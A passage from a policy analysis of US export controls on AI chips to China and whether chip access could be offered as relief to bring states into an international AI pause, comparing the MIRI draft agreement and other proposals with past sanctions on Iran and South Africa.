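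Neither reason gave China much to negotiate over. The administration did not offer to resume chip sales if China changed its weapons programmes or its treatment of minorities. Preserving the lead meant keeping China as far behind as possible, and a government is unlikely to agree to that even if it would agree to stop a particular activity.

Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that fell just under the limits. In October 2023 BIS changed the limits to cover those chips and extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a law firm's note to clients, reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement for operations in other countries was still fully in force. By then the presidency had changed hands and several other Biden-era rules had ended.

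A smaller measure from October 2022 did have a condition. BIS keeps a list of foreign companies whose use of American goods it cannot check, and it warned that it would move Chinese companies from this list to a stricter one if Beijing kept blocking visits by American officials. China's commerce ministry allowed visits, and that December BIS took about 25 Chinese companies off the first list. The episode shows that the United States can attach a condition to an export control and that China will sometimes meet one, though letting officials visit a few warehouses is a much smaller concession than joining a pause.

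### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia introduced the H20 chip in late 2023 to comply with the new limits. It has too little computing power to train large models well, but enough memory to run them very well. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, BIS restricted the chip in a letter to Nvidia on 9 April 2025. On the same day, the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%. China had just put export controls on seven rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers worldwide need for magnets.

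On 14 July Nvidia announced that the White House had assured it of licences to sell the H20 again. Trump administration officials then claimed, for the first time, that the ban had been negotiating leverage from the start. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, suggested that the United States had lifted it in return for rare earth magnets. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate, after trade talks in London the previous month, that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths".

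American negotiators may have told China privately what would end the ban, but nobody publicly connected the ban to a Chinese concession until it was over. Beijing could reasonably have concluded that retaliation works, and Rhodium Group reads the reversal as an implicit admission that retaliation did work. Lobbying could also explain the reversal, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump four days before the announcement.

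In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these chip sales to China in return for export licences. The condition was clear, but it applied to two American companies, so China's government could not meet or break it.

### The H200 rule

Trump met Xi Jinping, China's president, in South Korea in October 2025. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Trump said they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, but not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced generation. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, one generation older, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds.

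BIS turned this into a formal policy in January 2026. Until then, officials had started from the assumption that they would refuse a licence for such chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they would consider each application on its merits if the exporter certified that:

- American customers would not have to wait longer for their own orders;
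- total shipments of the chip to China would be at most half of those to customers in the United States;
- the Chinese buyer would screen its own customers and keep out unauthorised users;
- an independent laboratory in the United States would test the chips before export.

If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it could have shipped up to 300,000 to China. The rule set requirements for exporters and buyers but not for China's government. Because American orders came first, a shortage in the United States could end sales to China even if every Chinese buyer had complied.

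The closest thing to an open exchange involved a related control. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms, and China responded with sweeping new controls on rare earths. After the meeting in South Korea, each side suspended its measure for a year, with the American suspension running from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Both governments knew what they were getting and for how long. But the United States was giving relief in return for the removal of a Chinese countermeasure, which again showed Beijing that it could win relief by retaliating.

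Officials had argued that Nvidia should be free to compete with whatever Huawei could make, which implied that the limits on Nvidia's sales to China would rise as Chinese chips improved. Rhodium Group points out that this would give a Chinese government that wants looser controls an extra reason to support Huawei. The policy came close to setting a condition for lifting the controls, but it rewarded China for improving its chips, and a coalition trying to slow the spread of advanced chips would want to reward the opposite.

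### Tighter rules in November 2026

Chinese companies could generally still rent restricted chips in other countries until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a new rule in mid-November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. The announcement mentions no circumstances in which the rule would end. It states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

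The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres abroad now need a licence to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, and those already doing so have 90 days to get one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, except those to some American-owned buyers. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), BIS cited an "unacceptable risk of diversion" from those five countries.

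Beijing called the controls "economic coercion". In Schelling's terms they were closer to brute force, because the United States had not told China what it could do to have them lifted.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that Trump seemed to distinguish between limiting the best chips and continuing to sell older ones. This indicated which chips might be negotiable, but not what China would have to do to get them. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said officials in Beijing partly blamed divisions within the Trump administration for the new curbs. If so, they have reason to doubt that an agreement with one part of the administration would bind the others.

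### How Congress could limit a president's promise

Presidents have so far been able to ease the controls without Congress, which lets them grant or withdraw relief quickly. Several bills would change this.

Senators from both parties introduced the Secure and Feasible Exports (SAFE) Chips Act in December 2025, four days before Trump announced the H200 sales. For 30 months, the bill would require the Commerce Department to refuse licences for any chip more advanced than those China could already buy. After that, the department would have to brief Congress a month before it loosened the rules. If Congress passed the bill at the end of 2026, the ban would run until the middle of 2029, after Trump's term ends, so he could not offer China better chips whatever it agreed to do.

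Other bills are closer to becoming law. House and Senate leaders agreed to add three of them to the annual defence bill, and the last senator whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December 2026, as Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
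- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, and give those countries 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

Trump may have to accept the measures on chip sales in the defence bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace, in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), that Trump wants the bill's military spending too much to veto it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing as high as 65%.

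Each bill would affect a promise of relief differently. A fixed ban would stop the president from offering the best chips. A 30-day review would still allow the offer, but China would have to comply before knowing whether Congress would let each licence through. If blocking a licence takes an ordinary act of Congress, the president could veto it. Tracking chips would mostly make smuggling harder and would not forbid any future sale.

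A law that sets conditions for relief, as the American sanctions law on South Africa did, need not weaken the promise of relief. The chip bills rely instead on dates and congressional approval, so nothing China did would shorten the wait. A president could still use the bills to warn China that Congress would be harsher than he is. But the warning would matter to China only if he could hold Congress back, and the defence bill suggests that he can't.

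Domestic politics also affected the timing. Speaker Mike Johnson said that a consensus for limits was growing in November, after a scandal over Huang's links to a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The three measures had entered the defence bill in July, before the scandal, but it helped to move them forward while Beijing and Washington were trying to preserve a trade truce.

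### Three views of what the controls are for

Supporters of a lasting US lead in AI see no reason to set terms for ending the controls. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for such a lead in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. If China cannot get millions of advanced chips, he wrote, only the United States and its allies will have the most powerful models, at least for a time. AI may then help build better AI, making that lead durable. Many members of Congress hold a similar view. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said the three bills would keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from China and tag every chip that leaves the United States.

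Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in this policy as well as a strategic argument for it. The argument is coherent, but anyone acting on it cannot credibly promise relief, because if the purpose is to stay ahead, there is never a right time to sell China the best chips. A lead might later be useful in bargaining for a pause, but the people who built it would first have to convince China that their aim had changed.

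The Trump administration has treated at least some chips as something to trade. Rhodium Group distinguishes *foundational* controls, meant to hold back Chinese chipmaking and AI, from *transactional* ones, meant for bargaining. Limits on chipmaking machines are foundational, while limits on chip design software, which the administration imposed and withdrew during the 2025 trade dispute, are transactional. Controls on Nvidia's H20 chip were harder to classify, and American officials gave conflicting accounts of them.

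Lutnick also gave a commercial reason for selling the H20, which was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack". Saying this in public makes the chip less attractive to a government that worries about dependence. It also suggests that the sales served American interests, in which case China had no reason to make concessions in return for them.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises both approaches. It argues that smugglers get around the controls, that better algorithms reduce the need for the best chips, and that countries gain from spreading AI through their economies as well as from building the strongest model. It proposes adding limits on training and checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud, which allies would enforce together.

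These arguments are stronger against blocking China than against bargaining with it. Controls that fail to stop China may still hurt it a lot, and it might make concessions to have them lifted. Better algorithms may not weaken the controls either. Amodei argued that companies spend the savings on training still better models, so they want as many chips as before. That argument is weaker under a pause, because a state outside the pause would not be chasing an advancing frontier.

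Chatham House's complaint about inconsistency is more relevant to bargaining. Trump scrapped one set of Biden's rules in May 2025 and relaxed others, while Congress pushed to tighten them. Allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan could not plan around American policy. A target of chip denial would have the same difficulty and would also have to guess whether those allies would follow the next American change.

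### What relief is worth to China now

Beijing has refused some of the relief that Washington offered. Soon after the United States allowed sales of the H20, Chinese regulators called in Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. Rhodium Group notes that Chinese energy-efficiency rules from 2024 would technically bar the H20 anyway. In early 2026 Chinese officials held up imports of the H200 and told companies to buy it only when necessary. Faisal reports that by December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips.

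Chip controls also seem to have had a small place in the summits. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the leaders did not discuss them in Beijing in May 2026. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists no agreement on chips among the results of the May and September meetings. The results it lists are bodies to manage trade and investment, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, better communication about AI risks, and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027.

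Chinese companies appear to want the chips badly. More than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to data from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is about enough power for a million H100s, since each uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. SemiAnalysis also counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled in the roughly two weeks after the remote-access rule took effect. Huang acknowledged to the Senate in December that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

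According to a November 2026 comparison by Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 is the largest data centre in the world. China has plenty of electricity, so the main constraint on its data centres is the supply of chips.

China's own chips are nevertheless becoming good enough for some purposes. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported. DeepSeek's statement is about running a finished model for users, not training a new one, which is usually harder to move to unfamiliar chips and software.

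A state that joined a pause would have to give up frontier training, so it would want imported chips mainly for running existing models. DeepSeek's statement suggests that Huawei can meet part of that need, so China may value relief less in a pause than it would in a race. But China would still be short of chips. Rhodium Group argues that running AI throughout the Chinese economy requires enormous computing power, and that this may be a more immediate bottleneck for China than training.

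Beijing's refusal to buy could mean that it does not want American chips or that it does not trust the supply. A company that builds its systems around the H200 may have to rebuild them if the next president or Congress bans its export. Rhodium Group thinks Chinese companies have learned from the past few years to prepare for another crackdown even while they buy what they can. So Beijing might turn down chips that Washington could cut off in a month but still make concessions for a supply it could count on for ten years. Nobody has offered China such a supply, so its purchases of the H20 and H200 cannot show what it would concede to get one.

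China has objected more strongly to losing access to chips than it has pressed to regain it. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule, and Garcia Herrero said China needs to "stop this spiral of additional export controls". Beijing might therefore value a promise not to tighten the controls further more than permission to buy an older chip. But that promise is the hardest for a president to keep while Congress is writing its own restrictions.

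### Why the controls are not a test of enforcing a pause

The United States has never offered to sell China chips in return for an end to frontier training, so China's decision to keep training is weak evidence of how it would respond to such an offer. American companies have also kept training while the controls have been in place, so China would have fallen behind if it had stopped alone. In a pause, the coalition's members would stop too, and China would give up less by complying.

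The controls also allow far more computing power than a pause could permit. The November rule lets a foreign data centre provide Chinese companies with up to 12 million units of total processing performance before it needs approval for more. BIS calculates this measure by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 16,000 units, so the cap equals about 750 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips could complete a training run at the proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. The cap makes sense for limiting a competitor, but a customer could stay under it and still break the pause.

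The controls have only partly cut China off. It has been able to buy weaker chips legally, rent stronger ones abroad and smuggle in others, while Dutch and Japanese companies kept servicing many of its chipmaking machines. A determined coalition could do China much more harm, but it might also speed up China's effort to do without foreign suppliers, which the existing controls have already encouraged.

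The history would still affect the negotiations, because Chinese officials would use it to judge a new promise of relief, and it gives them reason to doubt one. The United States banned a chip, permitted it three months later and then charged its maker for the permission, which shows that its policy can change quickly. It has also kept restrictions from 2023 in force under a president who prides himself on making deals, which suggests that some controls are not negotiable.

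A pause coalition would also be withholding chips that the United States already withholds for other reasons. If China joined the pause and the coalition lifted its new restrictions, the controls of 2022 and 2023 would still bar China from buying the best chips, on the grounds that its army might use them. South Africa was in a similar position in the 1980s, when giving up nuclear weapons would not have ended the sanctions over apartheid. To give China anything for joining, the United States would have to loosen controls it never designed as part of a bargain, and persuade Congress, which is now writing them into law, to agree.

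## What published pause proposals offer states outside

The American controls on China came without terms for lifting them, but an AI pause agreement could include such terms. The most detailed attempt is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. States that join could buy chips, but they would have little recourse if the chips didn't arrive. Other proposals are vaguer about relief, and some would not require the coalition itself to pause.

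### What outsiders lose and members gain

In the MIRI draft, China is a founder of the coalition, and other countries are the targets of chip denial. The United States and China are the only initial members of the Executive Council, which acts by consensus. Either can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would track chips and set technical limits. Scher and colleagues think no agreement would be viable without both countries but set out no plan for using chip denial to bring China in.

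Under Article VI, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to states outside the coalition. Members would also need the Technical Body's permission to sell these states any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Outsiders could still rent computing power in the coalition's monitored data centres, though the commentary suggests that members could stop this too.

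Joining reverses the presumption against AI chip sales, so sales between members would normally go ahead. In return, a new member must accept supervision of its compute. The draft gives members 120 days from its entry into force to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. They must then update the register every 90 days, give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and accept continuous checks on how they use them. If inspectors cannot tell whether chips are being misused, the owner must switch them off. Scher and colleagues expect that developing secure monitoring built into the chips will take another two to five years, so usable relief would at first depend heavily on inspectors working on site.

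Members would need the Executive Council's consent for each transfer of chipmaking equipment, even to another member, because a factory can supply chips for many years after its owner leaves the agreement. The precaution is sensible, but it leaves new members dependent on the countries that already make chips.

The draft's 15 articles also don't explain how an outside state applies to join, how long the coalition may take to admit it, or when the state can expect its first chips.

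### Who settles disputes

Suppose Brazil joins, registers its data centres and orders 50,000 chips, but the United States refuses the export licence because of a trade dispute. The presumption of approval does not oblige anyone to sell. Brazil could complain under Article XI, and the United States would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Brazil could then ask the Executive Council to rule, but the United States could block any decision against itself.

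The two founders, the United States and China, could also each veto inspections of their own sites, because the Council must approve every inspection by consensus. If it approves one, the member must admit inspectors to the suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. To catch each other cheating, the two countries would have to rely on their intelligence services and the routine monitoring of declared data centres.

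The Council can also change the terms after a state joins. It can amend any article without a vote of the other members, who may only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. The head of the Technical Body can tighten the limits on training and chip clusters immediately, for up to 30 days, if waiting would create a security risk.

This flexibility has a good technical reason, which is that better methods have cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability by about two-thirds a year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. If the draft's ban on such research failed, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and two after the next to give the same protection. But a state deciding whether to join could not easily tell a necessary adjustment from the kind of growing demands that Japan's leaders feared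 in 1941.

### Protective actions and withdrawal

Article XII lets any member take "protective actions" when it has credible evidence that a state is building superintelligence, or is about to. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

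The draft sets terms for ending these actions. A member that attacks must publish the activities and facilities it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop if the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, or if the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips. It may not use the attack to seize territory or change the target's government. These rules address the problem Iraq faced after 1997, when American officials tied sanctions relief to Saddam's removal.

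These provisions apply only to protective actions. Before bombing a data centre, a coalition would have to tell the country what it could do to prevent the attack, but the coalition would not have to state conditions for ending the trade sanctions that came first. The attacker's promise also depends on the Council's review of the attack, and either founder could block that review.

Article XV of the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues lets a member leave if extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests". The member must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, it must send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to places the Council approves, or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond the precedents they found. Even after leaving, the state remains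 exposed to protective actions if it works towards superintelligence.

This rule stops a state from joining, stockpiling chips and then leaving to train a model. But it makes joining riskier for a state that doubts the coalition's promises. A country that joined with 50,000 chips would have to give up all its large clusters when it left, even if it left because its suppliers had stopped selling to it. Iran took a similar risk when it shipped out its uranium before receiving most of its sanctions relief.

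The surrender rule formally binds the founders too, but it is hard to imagine an American president who abandoned the pause dismantling or handing over the country's AI data centres as the rule would require. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters, or they could put important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them. Either arrangement would give China a way to punish an American withdrawal, which Iran lacked when the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018. But the switches would be dangerous, because either government could use them in an unrelated crisis.

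### North Korea and Iran as models

In a later post about states that refuse to join, the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes further incentives and penalties. New members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their costs, since monitoring is expensive for a small economy. States outside would face import bans on their AI services, restrictions on raw materials for chips, and sabotage of prohibited research.

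The post describes North Korea and Iran as "good historical examples" of how to deal with states that pursue dangerous technology. North Korea is an odd choice because it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. According to the draft agreement's own commentary, the consequences were not enough to stop it. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, as the team believes, a policy that makes building one expensive but doesn't prevent it has failed.

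The post describes the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme but omits the 2015 deal. The draft's commentary cites the deal as an example of the UN lifting most of its sanctions after Iran accepted limits, but does not mention that the United States withdrew three years later. A government considering whether to join a pause would probably ask about that withdrawal first.

These omissions matter less for the countries the team mainly has in mind. Its post relies more on blocking access to chips than on bargaining. The team argues that old chips will wear out and that no outside country could make advanced ones if China, the United States and their allies all cooperated. That is plausible for a state with few chips. The team considers membership vital for states that already have many, and hopes their dependence on trade with the United States or China will persuade them to join. The post does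 not discuss what happens if China also has to be persuaded.

### What the MIRI draft would mean for China

As a founder, China would gain a presumption that it could buy advanced American chips, which it lacks under current controls. It would also gain a veto over chipmaking equipment, so ASML, for example, could not ship an EUV machine to a factory in Arizona without China's consent. Iran never had comparable power over the countries that promised it relief.

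The United States would have the same veto over equipment for China, though, and Article VIII restricts research into making better AI chips. China would therefore have to curb the programme meant to free it from foreign suppliers. If the United States later cut off China's chip supply again, China would be less prepared than if it had never joined.

The pause would also preserve the American lead, since members would not have to share their existing models. The draft does not aim to equalise countries' chip holdings, although the Council could limit total production. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If he is right, a veto on the Council may not be enough to persuade China to join.

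Scher and colleagues propose reaching the full agreement in stages. The two governments would start with joint declarations, including a promise not to strike first with AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential reports on their data centres, notify each other of large training runs, and test ways of checking how chips are used. This would let each side see the other keep smaller promises first, as the interim agreement with Iran did. Unlike that agreement, the early stages include no relief. China and the United States would tell each other where their data centres are, but the existing chip controls would remain in full.

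### Other proposals

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would make dangerous training runs physically difficult as well as illegal. It combines limits built into chips, a registry that tracks them from factory to user, and controls on exports and production. They compare the three parts of their framework to a tax system. Governance is like setting the tax rates, enforcement is like withholding tax from wages, and verification is like auditing returns. None of these parts is a step for restoring a state's access to chips after it complies.

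Their pause could require a new member to give up less than MIRI's would. The thresholds they cite from regulatory proposals include 10^25 FLOP for a training run, ten times MIRI's limit, and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster. The second equals about 100,000 H100s, compared with the 16 that MIRI would leave unmonitored. Higher limits are easier to accept and check but permit more capable models. Like Scher and colleagues, they expect regulators to revise the limits as training methods improve.

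Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and deny them to adversaries. He wants the advantages of membership and the disadvantages of exclusion to grow steadily, and would admit less closely aligned countries that met the coalition's standards. This is a kind of exit condition, since a state could regain access by qualifying. But the standards include safeguards against AI-powered repression, such as limits on surveillance and on the domestic use of autonomous weapons. Meeting them could require China's leaders to give up some of their control over the country, a much larger concession than stopping large training runs.

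The table compares the three proposals by what they would mean for a state outside.

| Question | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Amodei's coalition of democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the state do? | Stop large training runs and some research, and register its chips | Keep training below a computing threshold | Meet the coalition's safety and political standards |
| Who judges compliance? | The Technical Body, under a US–China council | Independent audits and inspections | Not specified |
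| What does it get, and when? | Presumed approval for chip purchases once it is a member, with no delivery date | No step for restoring access in the framework | Chips and equipment once it is a member, with no timetable |
| What binds the coalition? | A year's notice and surrender of chips on leaving, but founders can block rulings | International rules still to be negotiated | Not specified |
| Does the coalition pause too? | Yes | Yes | No |

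Amodei's essays from autumn 2026 propose slowing AI rather than stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks the United States could join a coordinated slowdown without losing its lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) describes the last step as working with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". China might cooperate for its own safety, but it would get no chips in return.

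The second essay also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. In early December, however, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two positions are compatible if he considers such a freeze unlikely. It would require China's consent, but his plan to keep the export controls removes one of the main things the United States could offer in return.

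### Leverage and trust

Supporters of chip controls respond that the United States needs a strong position before it negotiates, and that the controls help build one. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead over China, partly for time to manage the risks and partly for leverage. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

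Chips are worth offering to China only if it lacks them. But China's need for chips does not make the offer believable, and the same chip advantage that gives China a reason to negotiate also gives it reason to worry about what happens after it signs.

Verification is the usual substitute for trust. Scher and colleagues assume that the parties will distrust each other, so they build most of their draft around inspections. The 23 recommendations include developing verification technology for the same reason. China could use inspections to confirm that American companies had stopped training, but not that Washington would still be licensing chips in five years.

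People also want the lead in AI for different reasons. Anthropic wants democracies to stay ahead of China, while others want leverage in negotiations. Both groups can support the same controls today, but they would disagree if China offered to pause in exchange for chips, and Chinese officials cannot know which group would prevail. Salib's approach avoids some of this difficulty because it ties the threat to a mutual deal from the start.

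Waiting to use the leverage also weakens it. Scher and colleagues warn that a pause will become harder to enforce as chips spread and supply-chain bottlenecks loosen. Huawei's growing output is already reducing what the United States can offer.

### Whether China might want a pause anyway

All of this assumes that China would see joining as a sacrifice. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. They expect both to find the political will if world leaders come to understand the danger.

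If China's leaders did come to fear superintelligence, they would have less to lose by joining a pause. In the earlier example of a harder threat with a weaker promise, complying spared the target an expected harm of 35 but meant a loss of 40, so it refused. If fear of AI reduced that loss to 30, the target would comply, even with the same doubtful promise. If China's leaders were frightened enough, they might want a pause even without an offer of chips, and would care mainly about whether the Americans had really stopped.

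This is why some people outside China want to persuade its leaders that AI is dangerous. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, argues that China needs to be "properly scared" of AI. Unlike tighter controls, persuasion can make complying a smaller sacrifice without making the promise of relief less believable. But an American warning may sound self-serving if it comes with a demand that China stay behind, so Chinese scientists and officials would probably be more convincing.

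The United States and China have already cooperated on narrower risks. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 agreement that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons, and Amodei welcomes White House steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. Neither measure stops China from training frontier models, so both are weak evidence that its leaders would accept a pause. A government worried about losing control of AI might still decide to regulate its own companies while training continues. It might also use the danger to argue for a larger role in writing international rules, or for a pause that gives it time to catch up. If China accepted foreign inspectors in its data centres, that would be much better evidence, because a government that only wanted the Americans to slow down would have little reason to allow inspections.

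## Exit terms for chip denial, tested against the evidence

### Why chips are harder to give back than oil money

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran was allowed to sell its oil in return for limiting enrichment. The money could pay for centrifuges, but selling more oil did not in itself bring Iran closer to a bomb. Chips are different, because the chips a state would regain by joining a pause are also the main thing it would need to break the pause. An H100 that runs a hospital's software can also be used to train a model.

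Chip relief is also harder to reverse than oil relief. When buyers stop taking a country's oil, it loses the income from new sales, but if a coalition ends chip sales after a breach, the target keeps every chip it has received, and those chips work for years. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the proposed ceiling, in under three hours, and a run a thousand times larger in 116 days. The coalition could still withhold spare parts, repairs and software updates, but that would wear the stock down only slowly.

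How much this matters depends on what the target already has. For a state with few chips, 100,000 would be a new capability. China has roughly two million H100-equivalents, so it would gain about 5%. China would probably concede little for so small an offer, and an offer big enough to influence it would also let it do more if it broke the pause.

The negotiators with Iran faced a smaller version of this problem, which Richard Nephew, the American team's lead sanctions expert, describes in *Six Months Later* (2016). Iran needed valves, pressure sensors and special metals for ordinary industry and for its permitted nuclear work, but a secret enrichment plant could use them too. Iran would have preferred no controls on these purchases, but the other governments refused because most of their experts thought a secret programme was Iran's most likely route to a bomb. They settled on a UN-based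 channel through which they would approve or reject each purchase.

Six months after the deal took effect, there was no public record of any request. Nephew thought suppliers were still wary of selling Iran anything that might help its nuclear programme, even when inspectors could check how Iran used it. Doing business with Iran was also generally difficult. A coalition could likewise set up a careful system for licensing chips and find that few chips pass through it.

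### Three ways to make chip relief safer

Supervised compute is the most direct safeguard. The target may use imported chips only at registered sites, where inspectors check whether the chips are running finished models or training new ones.

Supervision provides a warning, but it can't stop a government from expelling the inspectors and keeping the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place may let a state break out of the pause quickly. They estimate that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them. They accept the shorter warning time because leaving chips in place lets people keep using existing AI.

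The target has its own reasons to dislike supervision. Inspectors would learn where its data centres are and something about what they do, which would help an attacker or a commercial rival. A remote off switch would worry it more, and Chinese regulators have already questioned the security of Nvidia's H20. The coalition could let the target's engineers examine the switch, or install only a device that records how the chips are used. But with only a recording device, the coalition would lose its best way of withdrawing the relief.

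The coalition could also sell chips that run models well but train them slowly, as Nvidia's H20 does. If each chip had a seventh of the H100's speed, 100,000 of them would still exceed the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in less than a day, but a run a thousand times larger would take more than two years. Slower chips are therefore better at keeping a state from passing the frontier than at keeping it under a low ceiling.

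Even this protection may weaken. Scher and colleagues note that some newer models gain ability by doing more computation while they answer, so chips for running models also affect what those models can do. If somebody had already trained a model that was dangerous to run, slow training would offer little protection. China would also see second-rate chips as confirmation that the United States means to keep it behind, and Huawei can already meet part of China's need for such chips.

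Benefits other than chips avoid the danger. The coalition could cut tariffs, or let the target use existing models in the coalition's own data centres. It could quickly reverse either benefit, which makes them safer to offer, but a target that distrusts the coalition will concede less in return. For a small country, rented computing power may still be worth more than the training it gives up. China would probably want chips on its own soil, so supervised compute would have to be the core of any offer to Beijing.

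### A set of terms

The table sketches ten terms for chip denial. None of the pause proposals described earlier contains them all.

| Term | What it might provide |
|---|---|
| A demand the target can meet | Declare all large chip clusters and train nothing above a stated number of FLOP |
| An outside judge | A technical agency decides within 60 days whether the target has taken each step |
| Relief in stages | A fixed number of chips follows each verified step |
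| Authority to lift | Every supplier government signs its licences before the target starts |
| Usable relief | Software, parts and repairs come with the chips |
| Notice | Sales continue for 12 months after a decision to end them, unless the judge finds a breach |
| A penalty for reneging | The coalition forfeits a deposit, and the target may suspend matching steps |
| Snapback | Deliveries stop when the judge finds a serious breach |
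| The coalition's own pause | Members obey the same limits and admit the target's inspectors |
| An end date or review | Restrictions on a complying state lapse unless members renew them |

### What the target must do, and who decides

The terms for ending chip denial can require a result, such as ending dangerous AI work, or acts that inspectors can observe, such as declaring chips. A 2010 American sanctions law set overly ambitious terms: it would expire only after Iran had ended its nuclear programme, its support for armed groups and its missile development, including rockets for launching satellites. *The Elements of Sanctions Ripe for Reform*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, argues that such implausible conditions destroy the value of sanctions in a negotiation.

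A demand can also fail because it is unclear. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, President Trump's remarks often suggested a more limited aim than his officials' demands. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy, Iranians and other observers found it hard to tell what Washington wanted.

For North Korea, Nephew advised beginning with steps that are achievable, concrete and clear. In 38 North's *How to Structure Sanctions Relief in Any Future DPRK Deal* (2018), he proposed starting with the nuclear site at Yongbyon, which North Korea had offered to dismantle, even if it was only a small part of the programme. A chip coalition could similarly begin with the data centres it already knows about.

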